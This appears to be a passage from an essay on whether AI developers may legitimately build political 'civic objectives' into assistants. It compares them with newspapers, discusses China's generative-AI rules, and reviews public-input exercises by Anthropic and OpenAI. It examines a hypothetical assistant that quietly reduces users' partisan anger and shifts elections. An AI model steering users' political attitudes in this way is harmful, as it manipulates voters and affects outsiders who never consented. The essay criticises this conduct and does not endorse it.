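The woman's brother has never used the assistant. Some of his neighbours use it every day, and over a year they become less angry with the party that wants to deport him. Fewer of them come to a protest, and some who would have voted against that party stay at home. The company has affected his life as much as anyone's without anyone asking him.

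Lazar makes a similar point about data. When people let a platform collect information about themselves, the company can also draw inferences about others who never agreed, and nobody has the authority to accept burdens on someone else's behalf. Effects on others are a by-product of data collection but often the purpose of a civic objective. A company that wants a calmer country hopes to change how people treat one another, not just how they feel while using its product.

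In a hypothetical state election, five million people vote, two million of them use the assistant, and one party is on course to win by 51% to 49%, or 100,000 votes. If the assistant leads 3% of its users to switch from that party to the other, 60,000 votes change sides and the other party wins by 20,000. Even if all two million users had consented in writing, the three million voters who don't use the assistant would also live under a government elected because of its influence.

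A real developer's steering might do much less. People in the experiments reported how they felt or how they would vote, not how they actually voted, and the participants who warmed to the other party in the study by Kim and colleagues didn't change their views on policy. But anger also affects whether people vote, protest or give money. A company that trains its assistant to reduce anger can't assume the effects will be equal on both sides, because one side may have more to be angry about.

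This objection seems to imply that influence is illegitimate whenever it affects outsiders, which would make democratic politics illegitimate too. Every pamphlet or sermon that changes a vote affects people who never read or heard it, and nobody thinks its author needs their consent. So the company can fairly ask why it should be held to a stricter standard than a newspaper.

### Why a partisan newspaper seems acceptable

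A newspaper that openly supports the socialists tries to change its readers' politics, and few people dispute its right to do so. This is partly because readers know its position, but that openness is only one of several things in the newspaper's favour.

Most readers of a newspaper with a declared political outlook buy it at least partly for that outlook, so the paper is helping them towards an aim they already share. They rarely use it for unrelated tasks, such as doing their tax return. Everybody also gets the same pages, so a conservative who never buys the paper can read the editorial, find the error in it, and reply in another paper the next morning. Outsiders' freedom to join an argument that affects them is probably the best answer to the worry about them.

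People worry much more about a partisan press when one owner buys most of the newspapers in a region, even if he is open about his politics. Many countries limit such purchases. Until 1987, the United States also required broadcasters, though not newspapers, to present contrasting views on controversial issues, on the grounds that frequencies were limited. The justification for a partisan press evidently depended on the existence of other papers as well as on openness.

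A church has a stronger hold on its members than a newspaper has on its readers. Parents raise children in it before the children can choose, and someone who leaves may lose most of her friends. It may tell its members how to vote. But people go to church expecting moral guidance, the doctrine is public, and members of other churches can dispute it.

A small assistant with a declared outlook resembles the newspaper fairly closely. Gab advertises the conservative and Christian principles behind its model Arya, and a user who picks it over better-known rivals presumably wants those principles, though the model may not follow them. If a socialist group trained a rival assistant and described it just as honestly, I see no more reason to object to the assistant than to the group's newspaper.

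The comparison is less favorable to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Most of them came for help with work or homework, not to buy an outlook. The answers are private and differ from person to person, so an opponent can't read or reply to what the assistant told a voter, and the brother can't join a conversation he doesn't know about. Lazar points out that a modest influence on each person can add up to great power when one company has it over a whole public.

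These differences are matters of degree. A company could reduce them by publishing samples of its political answers for critics to examine, or by letting users choose among several outlooks. If it did both, and had plenty of competitors, it could reasonably claim to be doing what newspapers do.

### When a government declares the aim

An elected government is accountable to the public in ways the company is not. Suppose a parliament debated the invented company's aim and passed a law requiring every assistant to make people less hostile to the party they oppose. The brother's neighbours could vote for a party that promised to repeal it, whether or not they used an assistant. The government would also have to defend the law against an opposition motivated to attack it.

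But such a law would serve the people who passed it. The assistant would be calming the government's critics in the months before they decided whether to remove it, whereas the government's supporters oppose a party that is already out of power. An election can't authorise steering very well if the steering also affects the next election. An elected government therefore has a better claim than a company to set aims for the public, but also more need of limits on how it pursues them. Open advertising against smoking or drink-driving is much less of a problem because it doesn't help anyone stay in office.

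China is the hard case for the view that openness is enough to make an aim legitimate. Seven government agencies issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a public document that took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The official list of these values has twelve items, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom.

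Like a rule about balance, a rule about content isn't automatically a civic objective. The earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, from 2022, make the aim clearer by requiring companies to keep to "mainstream" values and actively spread "positive energy". A technical document from February 2024 also instructed companies to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to ensure that it refused at least 95% of them. It called for a second set of questions, on subjects including China's political system and its national heroes, that the model should hardly ever refuse.

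This openness has some value. A user in Shanghai who gets an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre can guess why, and in this respect she is better informed than a user of an American assistant with a secret political aim. Foreign businesses that build on a Chinese model know what to test for, and researchers can check its answers against a published rule.

China's Measures on generative AI openly require assistants to promote core socialist values, but this openness doesn't settle whether the aim is legitimate. The officials who wrote the rule don't owe their authority to free elections and can't lose it through them. The agencies invited comments on a draft in April 2023 and softened parts of it, but they decided what to do with the comments. The rule applies to every generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, so users can't escape the aim by switching to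 another lawful assistant. Users can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, so they could report an assistant for neglecting core socialist values, but they can't use this right to argue that an assistant shouldn't promote them. They also can't tell from words like "harmony" what the censors will require. Kant observed that a sufficiently powerful ruler has no need to hide his aims, and China's government is a good example.

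Openness may still win approval for an illegitimate aim. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents in China saw policies as more legitimate when they took the form of law, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The finding concerns perceived legitimacy and doesn't settle normative legitimacy, because a government doesn't gain the right to censor people merely by putting its rules into law.

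### What else a declared aim needs

Disclosing an aim may not be enough to make the power behind it legitimate. To judge legitimacy, Lazar asks what a power is for, how its holders use it, and what right they have to hold it. A good aim answers only the first question. He would want to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply for being a dictator. In *Lecture I* (2024), he concludes that the authority to exercise power must come from the community subject to it, through democratic procedures.

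Lazar's argument for publicity depends on authorisation. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret draw and keeps no record of it. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you can't tell her from an impostor, so the town has failed to give her any authority over you. People can't authorise a power they don't know about, or withdraw their permission if they don't know whether it still holds. Disclosure is necessary on this account, but only because it makes authorisation possible. The invented company has published its aim without asking anyone to authorise it, so the disclosure alone gives it no authority.

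How far this applies to steering is debatable. Lazar's strictest standards are for governing, which he defines as setting, implementing and enforcing an institution's norms, and an assistant that softens a summary doesn't enforce anything. But he also counts it as power when someone can shape people's attitudes and they can't do the same in return. He thinks all such power needs some answer to the three questions, with stricter standards as the stakes rise. A civic objective in a minor product would have to meet only minimal standards, while one in an assistant that most voters use would have to meet standards close to those we set for public bodies.

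Lazar also thinks that companies and governments owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the people they directly affect. This part of his view helps the brother most, because the company would have to explain itself to him and to everyone else whose elections it might change, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could assess. It would have to say why it thinks hostility is the problem, what evidence it has, and why it should be the one to act, not just that it wants a healthier democracy. Lazar calls Anthropic's publication of Claude's constitution a step forward, but adds that how Claude applies it is still opaque.

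Abiri starts from perceived legitimacy and reaches similar conclusions. He argues that people are more likely to accept a power as rightful if institutions they already recognise write its rules, if they can understand the reasons, and if they can have decisions credibly reviewed. Companies have mostly worked on review. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such a board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't explain why the company should have so much power over public speech.

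He wants public bodies to write or approve the most important rules for AI models, with published reasons, regular dates for revision, and a duty to answer petitions. This goes well beyond publishing a specification. He admits that an institution can hold consultations for show and never change anything as a result.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, put more weight on opposition than on approval. They argue that "the public interest" has no agreed meaning, so any body that claims to have found it will have left somebody out, and those people need a way to challenge that body. They must be able to organise, critics need information that doesn't come from the company, and the company's power must be divided so that no single group both makes the rules and judges complaints about them. This matters even in a democracy. If the brother isn't a citizen,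 he can't vote on the aim even when a parliament adopts it democratically, but an organisation that speaks for people like him could still challenge it.

Steering is harder to remedy than the decisions these writers mostly have in mind. An agency that wrongly stops someone's benefits can pay her the money. A user who has grown warmer towards a party over six months has no single decision to appeal, and may not want her old feelings back. The company could stop the steering and tell users the average effect it found. Since the gains in warmth faded in the experiments, stopping might undo much of the effect, though perhaps not after years of use. But it would not change the result of an election already held. People therefore need the chance to challenge a civic objective before the company builds it in.

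### What companies have asked the public

Developers seem to accept that they shouldn't decide everything themselves. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that OpenAI's chief executive wants decisions about AI to come from democratic processes, not from AI labs alone, and questions how this fits with the millions that labs spend on lobbying. OpenAI has also provided a standard for judging such efforts. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI creates team to inform AI models with public input* reports that the company defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group deliberates and its members "ultimately decide on an outcome" transparently.

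Anthropic came closest to this in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, and they proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

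Anthropic then trained a model on the public's rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this model was less biased than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and about as capable. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in a positive way instead of refusing to answer. So the public's rules changed how a model behaved, but this was a research model. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic described these efforts as "very preliminary".

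Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank outside reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, the longer constitution of January 2026, and list several Claude models among its authors. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes. The company has since held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic hopes that these discussions might inform the constitution, and describes an experiment that came out of them, in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, but doesn't report any change to the constitution's text.

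OpenAI first gave 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. Many teams found that people's views changed often, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). If so, a company that asked the public only once about a civic objective couldn't rely on the answer for long.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a larger exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI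 adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular groups of voters, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It put off a popular request for erotica until it had better safeguards.

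The refusal on tailored content was probably right, and it shows a weakness in asking people which answers they like. A participant who wants a persuasive leaflet for young mothers is thinking about her campaign, and the young mothers have no say. OpenAI notes that its study recorded individual preferences about particular prompts and didn't necessarily account for wider effects such as targeted persuasion. It would be even harder to learn this way whether the public accepts a civic objective, because participants would mostly have to judge its effects on people outside the conversation.

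OpenAI's exercise wasn't democratic by OpenAI's own definition. The company chose the prompts, didn't bring participants together to deliberate, and never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledges most of these limits, and says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. Cohen and Suzor see the same pattern across the industry, where companies tend to consult people on narrow questions and keep the right to decide which recommendations are feasible.

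A fully binding vote could still impose an aim on a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that a constitution made from the rules most participants like involves a kind of majority rule. If most participants approved of reducing hostility, the woman would be outvoted. The vote would be better than a private decision by the company's managers, but she would still need the right to refuse the steering for herself.

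The public doesn't seem eager to leave such decisions to companies. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Trust in the federal government was only slightly higher at 20%, although 71% wanted government involved. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. These answers concern AI in general, so they don't measure what people would think of a particular aim, but a developer that simply announced one would start with very little public trust.

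### Authorisation and free speech

A defender of the company might worry that requiring a public body to approve an assistant's political aims would give the government a say in what hundreds of millions of people hear about politics. Newspapers don't need permission to publish their editorials, and a country that required it would not have a free press. China has already shown how dangerous such government influence can be, and American civil liberties groups have raised a similar fear about the FTC's much milder proposal.

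This is a serious reply, and I don't think the work on authorisation fully answers it. The public institutions Abiri has in mind include legislatures and regulators, which a free press is supposed to monitor. If a government could approve reducing hostility as a civic objective, it could use that power to reduce hostility to itself.

Part of the reply depends on confusing whether a company is morally entitled to do something with whether the state may stop it. People have a legal right to say many things that they ought not to say. Someone can believe that the hypothetical company has no moral right to steer its users by default and still think that a law against doing so would be worse. Without such a law, critics could still put pressure on the company, and customers could leave.

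The demand for authorisation also applies mainly to developers that steer users by default in a product that a large part of the public uses. A developer that only wants to answer questions well has no civic objective, so it needs no one's permission for its answers. If a developer does have a civic objective, it can offer it as an optional mode, which secures its users' consent without involving the state but doesn't address the effects on everyone else. A small assistant with a declared outlook is similar enough to a newspaper that requiring more than disclosure would be hard to justify. The analogy with a newspaper editorial is weakest for a widely used product that steers people by default.

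Some proposals avoid direct control even in that case. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected citizens, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by AI labs, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win certain federal contracts, but it could give up the contracts and train its models however it liked.

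Random selection makes it harder for a government to pack the council, and the choice of three leaves some room for disagreement. The officials who advise and train the council would still have considerable influence, and Frazier expects the contracts to be so lucrative that few companies would refuse. If nearly every large developer adopted the same three documents, a civic objective that appeared in all of them would have some public authorisation, but users who disliked it would have few alternatives.
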